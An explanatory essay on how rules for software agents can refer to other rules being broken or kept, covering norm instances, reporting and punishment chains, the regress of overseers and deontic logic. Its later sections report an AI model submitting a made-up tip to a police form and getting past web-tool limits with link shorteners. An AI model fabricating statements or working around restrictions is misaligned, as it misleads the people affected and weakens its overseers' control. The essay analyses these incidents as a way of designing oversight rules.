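# Expressing norm violations and fulfilments inside the rules that govern software agents

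## What nested rules are, with an example used throughout

A nested rule is a rule that applies because somebody broke or kept another rule. Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues give a parking example in *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments*: drivers must park legally, and a driver who parks illegally must pay a fine. The second rule has no force until a driver breaks the first. People who write rules for software agents also need nested rules. A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation and has some freedom in how it does so. If one agent handles customer records and another watches it, the rule writers must decide what the second agent has to do about a leak, and what happens if it doesn't report one.

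Four rules cover such a case:

- R1: Agent A must not send customer records outside the company.
- R2: If A violates R1, monitor M must report to supervisor S within 24 hours.
- R3: If M violates R2, S must suspend M within 2 hours.
- R4: If M fulfils R2, S must answer the report within 8 hours.

Only R1 applies on its own. R2 and R3 take effect when there is a violation, and R4 takes effect when there is a fulfilment. The rules are the same whether M and S are programs or people.

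### A norm and its instances

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact, call a rule like R1 a "norm". *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a rule that prescribes what is obligatory, permitted or prohibited in a given situation. An agent obeys the norm by acting as it prescribes and violates it by not doing so. The agent must be able to do either, which separates a norm from a technical constraint.

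A norm usually covers many cases, and each breach happens in a particular one. The main example in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) is a rule in Milan that whoever drives into the limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. This is one norm, but every entry creates a separate debt with its own debtor and deadline. If a car enters at 9 a.m. and again at 3 p.m., its owner has two debts and can pay one and default on the other. Each debt is a norm instance, one application of the norm to a particular agent, object and time.

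Instances matter more once rules refer to each other. Suppose A leaks one record at hour 0 and another at hour 10. A has violated R1 twice, and on the natural reading M owes two reports, one by hour 24 and one by hour 34. If M sends only the first, R3 should apply to the missing second report and R4 to the first. If a rule's condition mentions only "a violation of R2", without specifying which one, we have to guess which report the rule applies to.

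Whoever writes a norm has some choice in how finely it divides into instances. Fornara and colleagues also discuss a ban on Italian libraries lending a DVD in the two years after its release. In their version, each new DVD creates a single prohibition that covers everyone registered with the libraries, so many agents can violate the same instance.

### The life of an instance

An instance can exist before anything is due under it. Chopra and Singh (2016) give an example in *Custard*, a language for working out from a database which norms agents have kept. When a patient signs up with a company that stores health records, the company becomes committed to authorising any third party within a day of the patient granting it access. The sign-up creates the instance, and the grant of access brings it into force. If the patient can no longer grant access, the instance expires without anyone having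 kept or broken the commitment. Under R2, by contrast, the leak creates M's duty and brings it into force at the same moment.

An instance can also expire after it has come into force. In the language of *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024), an obligation has a condition that must keep holding, and the obligation becomes inactive when the condition fails. If R2 had the condition that M is on duty, and S took M off duty at hour 10, M's obligation to report would expire then.

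Otherwise the instance ends in a fulfilment or a violation. Fornara and colleagues point out that doing the act before the time runs out fulfils an obligation but violates a prohibition, and that letting the time run out without the act has the opposite result for each.

Nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline, so if R2 told M to report but set no time limit, R3 could never apply. Similarly, nobody can finally fulfil a prohibition that has no end. A can violate R1 on any day, but R1 would need an end date before another rule could reward A for fulfilling it.

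The violation of an obligation is also an odd event, because it happens without anyone doing anything. In the Milan example, Fornara and colleagues attach a fulfilment to the driver's payment and a violation to the passing of the deadline. A program that applies R3 therefore needs a clock as well as a record of messages, since no message marks the moment when M fails.

### One leak, hour by hour

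Suppose A sends a customer record outside the company at hour 0. M reports it at hour 30, and S has by then suspended M, at hour 27. (Suspension ends M's monitoring work but leaves M able to send a message.)

| Hour | Event | Effect under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends the record out | A violates R1. R2 comes into force, and M has until hour 24. |
| 24 | No report has arrived | M violates R2. R3 comes into force, and S has until hour 26. |
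| 26 | M is still at work | S violates R3. |
| 27 | S suspends M | The suspension is an hour too late to fulfil R3. |
| 30 | M reports the leak | The report is six hours too late to fulfil R2, so R4 does not apply. |

The violations at hours 24 and 26 are nested violations because M and S could not have committed them if A had kept the record inside the company. S's two hours run from M's failure at hour 24, not from the leak, so a supervisor who meets the deadline may still leave a silent monitor in place for 26 hours after the leak. S's own violation has no consequence because no fifth rule refers to it.

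R4 gives the least obvious result. S receives a true report of a real leak at hour 30 but does not have to answer it. A rule writer may well not want this, since the leak still matters even if the report is late. If S should answer any report from M, the rule's condition should be "M reports" rather than "M fulfils R2". S would then have had until hour 38 to answer. Had M reported at hour 20, either condition would have required S to answer by hour 28, and R3 would never have applied.

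This timeline treats a violation as final. Chopra and Singh prove that in their language, a norm instance violated at one moment stays violated at every later one. Oren and colleagues, writing about commercial contracts, allow a violation to end. In their example, a garage has seven days to repair a car. It is in violation from the end of the seventh day until it finishes the repair, after which it counts as having fulfilled the obligation. If R2 worked that way, the report at hour 30 would fulfil it and R4 would apply after all. Either meaning of "violated" is workable, but R1 to R4 use the first.

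Chains of this kind already appear in programs for agents. Yan and colleagues show one in which an agent, Alice, has three seconds to reach a goal. If Alice fails, and is not in an emergency, a fine becomes due and a second agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply it. If Bob does not, the program issues a sanction that removes Bob from the system.

### Preventing a breach or responding to it

An engineer may object that the company should simply make A unable to send records out. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, call this regimentation. Following earlier work by Jones and Sergot, they distinguish it from regulation, or enforcement after the fact, where agents can break the rule but the system gives them reasons not to. They add that a constraint nobody can violate looks less like a norm than like a physical law. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation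 Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the difference in terms of the states a system can reach. Regimentation deletes the steps that lead to a violation, while enforcement keeps them and attaches a consequence, such as a penalty, that makes them a bad choice.

If a mail gateway blocked every customer record and A had no other way to send one out, A could not violate R1, and R2, R3 and R4 would never apply. The same happens in Custard, where Chopra and Singh assume that access controls guarantee every authorisation, so a search for violated authorisations always comes back empty. An author could write a rule that depended on such a violation, but it would never apply.

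Regimentation has limits, though. Noriega and colleagues observe that a bank's software can keep an account from going overdrawn but cannot keep a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Grossi and colleagues give another example, the duty to return library books within two weeks. Duties to act are generally awkward to regiment. The company could write a program that cuts M off automatically at hour 24, but that would replace R3, a rule for S, with a mechanism that doesn't involve S.

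Even where regimentation is possible, it is not always desirable. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that breaks a 50 km/h limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency. Most people would excuse this breach, but a hard speed limiter would prevent it. They warn that digital settings make it tempting to turn norms into constraints, because constraining people is much easier there than in the physical world. Deliberate breaches can also be evidence that a norm needs changing, and regimentation removes that evidence.

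In *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith use "monitoring" to mean establishing whether someone is keeping to the norms. They note that it becomes fundamental once a system cannot prevent every violation. R2 assigns this work to M, and R3 is there because M can fail too.

### Other rules about rules

Two other kinds of rule also refer to rules, and it is easy to confuse them with nested ones.

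A higher-order norm governs which norms may be made. Grossi and colleagues retell a story by the legal philosopher Bulygin about a king, Rex, who appoints a Minister with power to legislate but not to alter Rex's own commands and permissions. If Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and the Minister then bans it for the whole week, the ban has no effect on Saturday. The story involves no violation, only a limit on what the Minister can enact. "Only S may give M new duties" would be a higher-order norm for the company. R3 is different because its condition is a fact about M's conduct under an existing rule. Noriega and colleagues use "metanorm" for norms about changing norms, whereas others reserve it for norms that require agents to act against violators or against those who let violations pass. R3 is a metanorm in the second sense.

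"Ought" operators can also be stacked, as in "S ought to see to it that M ought to report leaks". S complies by imposing a duty on M, whether or not M ever sends a report. The health-records company likewise keeps its commitment by creating an authorisation. A language may allow such stacking and still give an author no way to mention a breach. Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos (2011), in *Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations*, report that Singh presents a logic of commitments in which one commitment can contain another, but does not discuss operators for fulfilment or violation.

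A nested rule can refer to a violation or fulfilment in what it requires, not only in its condition. Cranefield and colleagues describe an agent that is willing to risk violating a certain rule, but adopts a policy that requires avoiding any violation of it between two given moments, such as while the boss is in the office.

### Two senses of "expressible"

Asking whether a rule language can express R2 raises two questions. Can an author write "violated R1" inside another rule, using a violation predicate, and can the author require the same behaviour without one? An author can easily rewrite R2 without the predicate as "If A sends a customer record outside the company, M must report to S within 24 hours." M has the same duty as before, but the rule is no longer linked to R1. If the company later amends R1 so that A may send records to its auditors, the original R2 will not require M to report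 those permitted transfers, but the rewritten version will until somebody changes it.

Published work contains both practices. Cranefield and colleagues point to research by Dignum and others whose logic had a symbol for violation, but whose examples of one obligation depending on another used the occurrence or absence of the required action instead. They also describe a language by García-Camino and colleagues in which the software detects violations as they happen and applies sanctions, such as reducing an agent's credit, although violations "cannot be expressed within the normative rules themselves". Software can therefore detect violations without letting an author write further rules that depend on them.

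The rewriting takes little work for a single action like sending a record. Cranefield and colleagues doubt that it extends easily to rules with more complicated timing, and their example supports this doubt. A publisher who has taken payment for a subscription must send one issue every month for a year. The publisher can break that rule in any of the twelve months, so an author who may not write "violated" has to spell out each possible failure in the condition of every rule that depends on the violation.

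## Finding the oversight rules that must mention a violation

A rule writer has to choose, for every requirement that depends on A's conduct, between referring to a violation ("if A violates R1") and describing the conduct itself ("if A sends a customer record outside the company"). The wording of the source documents is an unreliable guide, because a policy may use the word "breach" for an event that breaks no rule, or describe a violation without using any such word. The following procedure sorts the requirements into these two kinds.

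1. Put each requirement into the form "when X happens, agent Y must (must not, may) do Z by time T". A sentence that contains two duties becomes two rules.
2. Look for words that compare conduct with a standard. "Breach", "failure" and "overdue" are obvious, but "unauthorised", "repeated", "corrective" and "in good standing" do it too.
3. Name the rule that sets the standard. If there isn't one, the word refers to an event or a harm, and the requirement is not nested.
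4. Imagine that somebody amends that other rule while everyone's conduct stays the same. If the response ought to change as well, mark the requirement as depending on a violation or fulfilment. If it ought to stay the same, write the event.
5. For each marked requirement, note which norm instance it concerns, who can break or keep it, and when the clock starts.
6. Work through the rules in the other direction. For every duty, ask what should happen if the agent breaks it and what should happen if the agent keeps it. "Nothing" may be the right answer, but somebody should have chosen it.

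The fourth step mostly decides whether a rule must mention a violation. If the company gives M 48 hours to report instead of 24, S should not suspend M at hour 26, so R3 has to mention the violation of R2. By contrast, a requirement that M log every record that leaves the company should mention only the event, because the log should still include transfers to auditors if the company later permits them.

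The sixth step finds gaps, such as the missing rule for an S that breaks R3.

### Seven patterns

Most of the marked requirements follow a few patterns. The table gives one example of each pattern for the company with agent A, monitor M and supervisor S.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Reparation | If A violates R1, A must ask the recipient to delete the record within 4 hours. |
| Sanction | If A violates R1, A's computing budget falls by a tenth for a month. |
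| Duty to report | If A violates R1, M must report to S within 24 hours (R2). |
| Duty to punish | If M violates R2, S must suspend M within 2 hours (R3). |
| Loss of a permission | A may search the whole customer database until A violates R1. |
| Threshold count | If A violates R1 three times in 30 days, S must take A out of service. |
| Reward or release on fulfilment | If A keeps R1 for a whole quarter, A no longer needs approval for bulk searches. |

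A sanction and a duty to punish can have the same effect on the offender, but a duty to punish can itself be violated. As a sanction, accounting software could cut A's budget without anyone having to act. R3 instead puts a duty on S. If S neglects it, that is a further violation, which another rule could refer to.

The loss of a permission changes the status of later acts. A search that was allowed on Monday becomes a violation on Tuesday because of a leak in between, so a monitor that checks only Tuesday's search cannot detect the violation. For a threshold count, the author has to decide whether one message with three customer records is one violation or three, and needs a language that can count, such as Chopra and Singh's Custard. For the release in the last row, the end of each quarter gives R1 the end date it otherwise lacks. R4 also fits this row, because M receives the answer from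 S in return for reporting on time.

Research on accountability offers a check on the list. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) survey how other disciplines use the term and ask what software agents would need to hold one another to account. They take four remedies for a failure from Gibbons, who writes about public services: putting the error right, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. Reparation covers the repair and the compensation when the violator provides them. The guarantee doesn't fit any row because it usually means changing the rules, the training or the monitoring. A rule can oblige S to review R1 after a leak, but it can't state in advance what the new R1 should be.

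The survey also shows a stage that rule writers easily leave out, which is justification before a sanction. In Schillemans's account, the agent explains its conduct, and the other party questions the explanation before deciding on a sanction. Lindberg describes a right to sanction somebody who fails to justify a decision. Written as rules, this would oblige A to explain a leak to S within a day and let S punish A if the explanation is missing or inadequate. The punishment then depends on A's failure to justify the leak, not just on the leak itself. Cranefield and Oren point out that this lets an agent show that circumstances outside its control caused the violation.

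### Breaches in European law

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk are exempt. If the organisation notifies the authority after 72 hours, it must give reasons for the delay.

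Under the procedure, neither "breach" nor "late" means a violation in this rule, although it looks like a nested rule in which a missed deadline triggers a second duty. A personal data breach is a failure of security, which can happen to an organisation that has kept every rule. A late notification need not be a violation either, because the 72 hours apply only "where feasible". The duty to give reasons depends on the time that has passed, and the reasons help the authority judge whether the organisation broke the rule.

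Suppose a programmer wrote the second duty as "if the organisation violates the duty to notify, it must give reasons". An organisation with a good excuse would not have violated the duty, so it would not have to state the excuse. The authority then could not tell it apart from an organisation that had no excuse.

Writing the event into the rule has a drawback here too. The 72-hour limit appears twice in the article, in the duty to notify and in the duty to explain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 96 hours, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* adds that organisations would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk to individuals. Software that stored the limit separately for each duty would need two corrections.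 If somebody corrected only the duty to notify, the software would require reasons for some notifications that were on time.

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a different kind of condition, which depends on what someone believes or has reason to believe about a violation. It covers providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market under their own name. A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Reasonable suspicion triggers this duty even if the system later turns out to conform, while a hidden defect that nobody could have suspected does not. A rule language that has only violated(...) cannot express this condition, so rule authors also need a way to write "Y has reason to believe that violated(...)".

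Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Providers usually have up to 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment, which a rule author can write as events. The definition also includes infringements of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Writing these infringements as events would mean listing every way to break every such law, so the violation predicate is hard to avoid here.

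As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to comply with Article 20. It belongs to Section 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

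Article 73 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1, so it probably has little to apply to before December 2027. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for the article in September 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the final version as still unpublished in 2026. Separate duties for the largest general-purpose models, including reporting duties, kept their original dates, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

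### A reporting duty for an AI model

Some reporting duties apply to the AI itself. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to report any rogue behaviour it knows of, its own or another AI's, to the relevant principals, even if they have not asked. The principals are Anthropic and the businesses and people whose instructions Claude acts on. "Rogue" behaviour is roughly an AI acting on its own in ways that people cannot correct or control.

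This is a duty to report in the sense of R2, because it applies when an AI has failed to meet a standard of conduct. Unlike R2, it has no time limit and no stated consequence for failing to report. A company that wanted to follow it with a rule like R3 would first have to add a deadline. In the constitution, Anthropic also says that, for now, it wants Claude to rule out whistleblowing to outsiders without authorisation. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents report one another.

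### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from 2026 shows why the act and the report need separate rules. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model submitted a made-up tip, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description near the scene.

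According to police dates reported in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. (The Japanese outlet ITmedia, in *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, dates the notification to 8 October.) The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact.

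The model may not have broken any rule it had been given. According to Anthropic, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms. It is debatable whether a false witness statement is destructive, so a reporting rule that began "if the model violates its instructions" might never have applied. ITmedia describes a clearer violation by the same model, which was told to fill in a form without submitting it. It submitted the form anyway, mistakenly believing that another confirmation screen would follow.

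A company that wants to hear about both cases can make the event itself trigger the reporting duty, as in "if the model submits a form on a live website", or it can ban such submissions and require reports of violations. Using the event is simpler, but the ban is better if the company expects to add exceptions, for instance for websites whose owners have agreed to the tests.

The delay was a second failure. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another 9 to tell the police, who called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The police did not say that the delay broke a fixed deadline, so it may not have been a violation in the sense used for R2.

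A reporting deadline would have covered only part of the problem. Under the GDPR and Article 73 of the AI Act, the clock starts when the organisation becomes aware of the event. Such a clock would have started on 28 September, and the 72 days before that would not have counted. A monitor that never looks could never miss such a deadline. R2 avoids this by starting the clock at the leak, but then M can violate R2 even if it had no way to know about the leak. The usual solution is two rules, one requiring M to review each of A's transcripts within, say, seven days, and another requiring M to report a leak within 24 hours of finding it. S can then treat a failure to review differently from a failure to report.

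### "Or else" as a nested rule

Rule writers often attach the consequence to the rule with the words "or else". In *A Grammar of Institutions*, the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom (1995) treat this phrase as one of five parts of a statement about conduct: attributes (who it applies to), a deontic (must, must not or may), an aim (the act), conditions (when and where) and an "or else" (the consequence of not following it). The parts are abbreviated as ADICO, with the I taken from "aim". "M must report a leak to S within 24 hours, or else S will suspend M" contains all five.

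Crawford and Ostrom reserve the word "rule" for statements with all five parts and use "norm" for those that lack only the "or else". They count a threat as an "or else" only if the people entitled to decide on the consequence have done so, another norm or rule changes what somebody must, must not or may do once a breach occurs, and some norm or rule deals with monitoring. A "no parking, or else" sign fails this test if no official has the power to fine anyone.

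An "or else" is therefore short for at least one further statement about somebody else's conduct, which the original grammar leaves outside the sentence. In *nADICO: A Nested Grammar of Institutions*, Christopher Frantz and colleagues (2013) allow the "or else" part to hold a complete statement, which can have its own "or else". R1 to R3 then become one sentence: A must not send customer records outside the company, or else M must report to S within 24 hours, or else S must suspend M within 2 hours. This is written ADIC(ADIC(ADIC)) in the paper's notation. The grammar also allows several consequences side by side, joined by "and", "or" or "either ... or", so the same leak could oblige M to report it and A to ask for the record's deletion.

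The nested form clearly shows who has to act at each level and where the chain stops. It suits reparation, reporting and punishment best, because those follow directly from a single breach. R4 doesn't fit naturally into the chain, because S has to answer when M keeps R2, and "or else" introduces what happens when M doesn't. An author would write R4 as a separate statement with M's timely report among its conditions. A rule about a third violation in 30 days also needs its own condition.

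### Punishing those who do not punish

Adding another "or else" doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. S loses a monitor by suspending M, so S may prefer to overlook a missed report. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem with computer simulations in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986).

His "norms game" has 20 players, who each get four chances to cheat in every generation. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Each chance has a random probability of being seen, and a player cheats if that probability is lower than the player's "boldness". Anyone who sees the cheating may punish it, with a probability equal to that player's "vengefulness". When this happens, the cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. Both traits take one of eight levels from 0 to 1. After each generation, the most successful players leave two copies of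 themselves, the least successful leave none and the others leave one, with occasional random mutations.

Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with a great deal of cheating and almost no punishment, two ended with little of either, and only one ended with little cheating and a moderate willingness to punish. His explanation is that punishers first make cheating a losing strategy, so boldness falls. But each punisher bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so players who leave the punishing to others do better. Vengefulness then falls, and once it is low enough, cheating becomes worthwhile again.

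In the "metanorms game", a player who sees cheating and lets it pass can also be punished, with the same point losses as when a cheat is punished. All five runs ended with high vengefulness and little cheating, because players lose 2 points for punishing a cheat but 9 if they are punished for letting one go. Anyone who expects more than two punishments for every nine cheats they let go will therefore lose fewer points by punishing.

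This argument for rules like R3 seems strong, but it assumes that each player has a single level of vengefulness, which governs both the punishment of cheats and the punishment of those who let cheats go. The second kind of punishment also loses the punisher points, and nobody in the game punishes a player for failing to carry it out. One would therefore expect players to neglect it, but in this model they can't do so without also becoming softer on cheats. Software agents have no such built-in link, so a developer can build an S that reliably acts on A's leaks but never acts on M's silence.

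The result is also less stable than Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations suggest. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model for *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and found that they could get the opposite results by running the simulation past the early stage those runs covered, or by slightly changing some of the parameters or assumptions that Axelrod had made arbitrarily.

The account of the incentives still holds. Punishing puts whoever does it at a disadvantage, and a second level of punishment can outweigh that disadvantage if somebody reliably provides it. The simulations don't show that a second level will sustain itself. The company therefore needs an S with a reason to apply R3, and the text of R3 doesn't provide that reason.

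### Who oversees the last overseer?

M watches A, S watches M, and nobody watches S. A fifth rule could require a director to act when S violates R3, but then somebody would have to watch the director. Each added rule moves the gap up a level, and a finite set of rules must either leave someone unwatched or make the chain of oversight circular. There are three common ways to end the regress.

The company can make a person the last overseer. That person can still make mistakes, but they answer to an employer, a court or the public, all of which are outside the rule set. Cranefield and Oren, citing Day and Klein, describe how elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and could face trial if they lost its confidence.

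The main burden of oversight is the attention it requires. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which Claude carried out. Reading those at one a minute, eight hours a day, would have taken a person more than 70 working years. People at the top of such a system see only what the levels below pass up to them, so they depend on the monitors they are supposed to oversee.

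Outside scrutiny can help with this. Anthropic's earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company found that set while gathering transcripts for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Overseers can also watch each other. Professional associations work roughly like this, since doctors or lawyers judge the competence of their peers, sometimes with a public tribunal behind them. In the company, M could have a duty to report S for violating R3. This needs no further level of oversight, but it would work badly here because S violates R3 by failing to suspend M, so M would have to report that it was still at work. A second monitor with no stake in the matter would be better, but the company would have to run two monitors and give both access to the records. Even then, the two might agree to overlook each other's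 failures, and if both run on the same model, they may miss the same things.

The last option is to regiment the top level, for instance by replacing R3 with a timer that cuts M off at hour 24. The timer would enforce the deadline without exception, even when the report was late for a good reason. If a network fault had delayed the report, the company would lose its monitor just when something else was going wrong. Someone also has to maintain the timer, so the company still needs human oversight to decide who may change the code and who tests it.

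Anthropic chose a form of regimentation after the Philadelphia case. It ended the test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern's (2026) *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A model without a connection can't submit a form to the police, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. But the company can't test how its models behave on the live web while the block lasts.

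A barrier also ends the regress only if the agent can't get around it. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes as Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In some cases Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The tool's developers may have thought of these limits as regimentation, but Claude could break them, so somebody still had to watch for violations.

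## Choosing what "violated" and "fulfilled" mean

R2 begins "if A violates R1", so a program that applies R2 has to work out when that condition is true. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of violation since the 1950s. The simplest logic of obligation has no symbol for a violation, while some later logics record who broke which rule and when. A more detailed definition requires the program to keep more records, so a rule writer should know what problems a less detailed one causes.

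### Chisholm's paradox

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its best-known version, standard deontic logic, adds the symbol O, for "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic. Op is true if p holds in every ideal alternative to the actual world. Two of its principles matter here:

- K: if O(p → q) and Op are true, then Oq is true.
- D: Op and O¬p are never both true.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that this logic fails on obligations that arise from a breach. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, but ought not to tell them if he doesn't go. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, give a software version with errors and warnings. To adapt it to the company, let l mean "A leaks a record" and r mean "M files a report".

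1. A ought not to leak: O¬l
2. It ought to be that if there is no leak, M files no report: O(¬l → ¬r)
3. If there is a leak, M ought to file a report: l → Or
4. There is a leak: l

Line 1 is R1, line 3 is R2 without its deadline, and line 2 rules out false alarms. All four can obviously be true together, but the logic turns them into a contradiction:

5. Line 2 and principle K give O¬l → O¬r.
6. Lines 1 and 5 give O¬r, so M ought not to report.
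7. Lines 3 and 4 give Or, so M ought to report.
8. Lines 6 and 7 contradict principle D.

Without line 4 there is no contradiction. A company that tested its rules with a checker built on this logic would find nothing wrong until the first leak, which is when it needs R2.

Rewriting the rules doesn't help much. If the author writes R2 as O(l → r), in the same form as line 2, it adds nothing to R1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* points out that a sentence of this kind already follows from line 1. No ideal world contains a leak, so "if there is a leak, M reports it" is trivially true in every ideal world, and so is "if there is a leak, M deletes the logs". M would therefore have no duty to report even after a leak. If the author instead changes line 2 to ¬l → O¬r, that line follows from the fact that there is a leak, so it adds nothing either.

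Giving up principle D is worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that the usual logics of this family still yield both Or and O¬r, which together imply that everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

An author might drop line 2 and accept false alarms. Lines 1 and 7 still give O(¬l ∧ r), meaning that it ought to be that A doesn't leak and M reports a leak. Logicians call this the "pragmatic oddity". It becomes a contradiction again if r means a true report. A true report of a leak requires a leak, and in this logic whatever an obligatory thing implies is also obligatory, so M's duty to report would imply that A ought to leak. James Forrester published a puzzle of the same kind in 1984, in which a man must not kill, but must kill gently if he does kill. Since killing gently is killing, it follows that he ought to kill.

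The trouble arises because O refers only to ideal worlds, where nobody has leaked anything, while R2 is about what to do in a world where somebody has. According to the Stanford article, almost all logicians agree that a one-place "ought" and an ordinary "if" can't express a rule like R2.

Meyer and his co-authors avoid the contradiction by using several numbered O symbols, one for each frame of reference. M's duty to report after a leak and its duty to stay silent otherwise then belong to different frames, and principle D applies only within a frame. José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead separate ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally there is no leak and no report, but once A has decided to leak, M's actual obligation is to report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. M should follow the actual obligation, because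 if it followed the ideal one it would not report the leak.

### One symbol for every violation

R3 depends on M's breach of R2, so the author of R3 needs a way to refer to a breach. The philosopher Alan Ross Anderson provided one in 1958 by defining obligation in terms of violation. He added a constant, V, for a bad state of affairs, and defined Op as □(¬p → V), where □ means "necessarily". So p is obligatory if its absence necessarily brings about V. Anderson also required that V be avoidable (¬□V). Stig Kanger independently started from fulfilment, with a constant d for "all normative demands are met", and defined Op as □(d → p).

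Anderson's constant has had several readings. Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, describes a version in which a forbidden action is one that entails the application of a sanction. This reading doesn't work for oversight, because a leak that nobody punished would break no rule, and the company has R3 because somebody may neglect to act. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, describes V in Anderson's 1967 system as "the violation" or "the bad thing". If V just means that somebody has broken a rule, the definition may be circular as a philosophical account of obligation, but it is still usable as notation.

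R1 becomes □(l → V), so V is true once A has leaked a record. Adding R2 as □((l ∧ ¬r) → V), meaning that a leak without a report makes V true, has no effect because it already follows from R1. V is true after a leak whether or not M reports it, so S can't tell from V whether M reported the leak. If the author wrote R3 as "if V, S must suspend M", S would have to suspend M for A's leak, even if M had reported it within the hour.

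The reduction doesn't remove Chisholm's paradox either, since all of standard deontic logic can be derived within it. M's duty not to report is □(r → V), and M's duty to report is □(¬r → V). Together they imply □V, which makes a violation unavoidable and contradicts ¬□V.

### Adding actions and labels

In 1988 John-Jules Meyer moved Anderson's idea into dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about what programs do. The formula [α]p means that p is true after somebody performs the action α. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, his retrospective on this work, gives the basic definitions:

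- α is forbidden if doing it leads to a violation: Fα = [α]V.
- α is permitted if it is not forbidden: Pα = ¬Fα.
- α is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden: Oα = [not-α]V.

R1 is now [leak]V. R2 is [leak][not-report]V, which means that if A leaks and M then doesn't report, the result is a violation. The ban on false alarms is [not-leak][report]V. M's two duties no longer conflict, because one applies after A leaks and the other after A refrains from leaking. The formulas are all hypothetical, though. They give the result of a leak if there is one, but the logic can't express that A has actually leaked something, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as a log.

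Using a single V still causes a problem. A's leak makes V true, and M's report doesn't undo the leak, so V is still true after the report. By Meyer's definition, any action that leads to V is forbidden, so M is forbidden to report as well as to stay silent. Meyer describes a refinement from 1994 that classifies actions by how they change the situation. An action is a deterioration if it changes V from false to true, an improvement if it changes V from true to false, and indifferent if it leaves V unchanged. M's report and M's silence would both be indifferent, so the refinement still doesn't distinguish them.

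Giving each rule its own violation constant solves this. If V1 stands for a breach of R1 and V2 for a breach of R2, A's leak makes V1 true and M's silence makes V2 true. R3 becomes V2 → O(suspend M), and S no longer has to suspend a monitor that reported on time. Meyer and colleagues use such a label in a library example, where a borrower who fails to return a book within three weeks must pay a fine of $2. Their label includes the borrower and the book as well as the duty, so the librarian knows whom to fine and for what.

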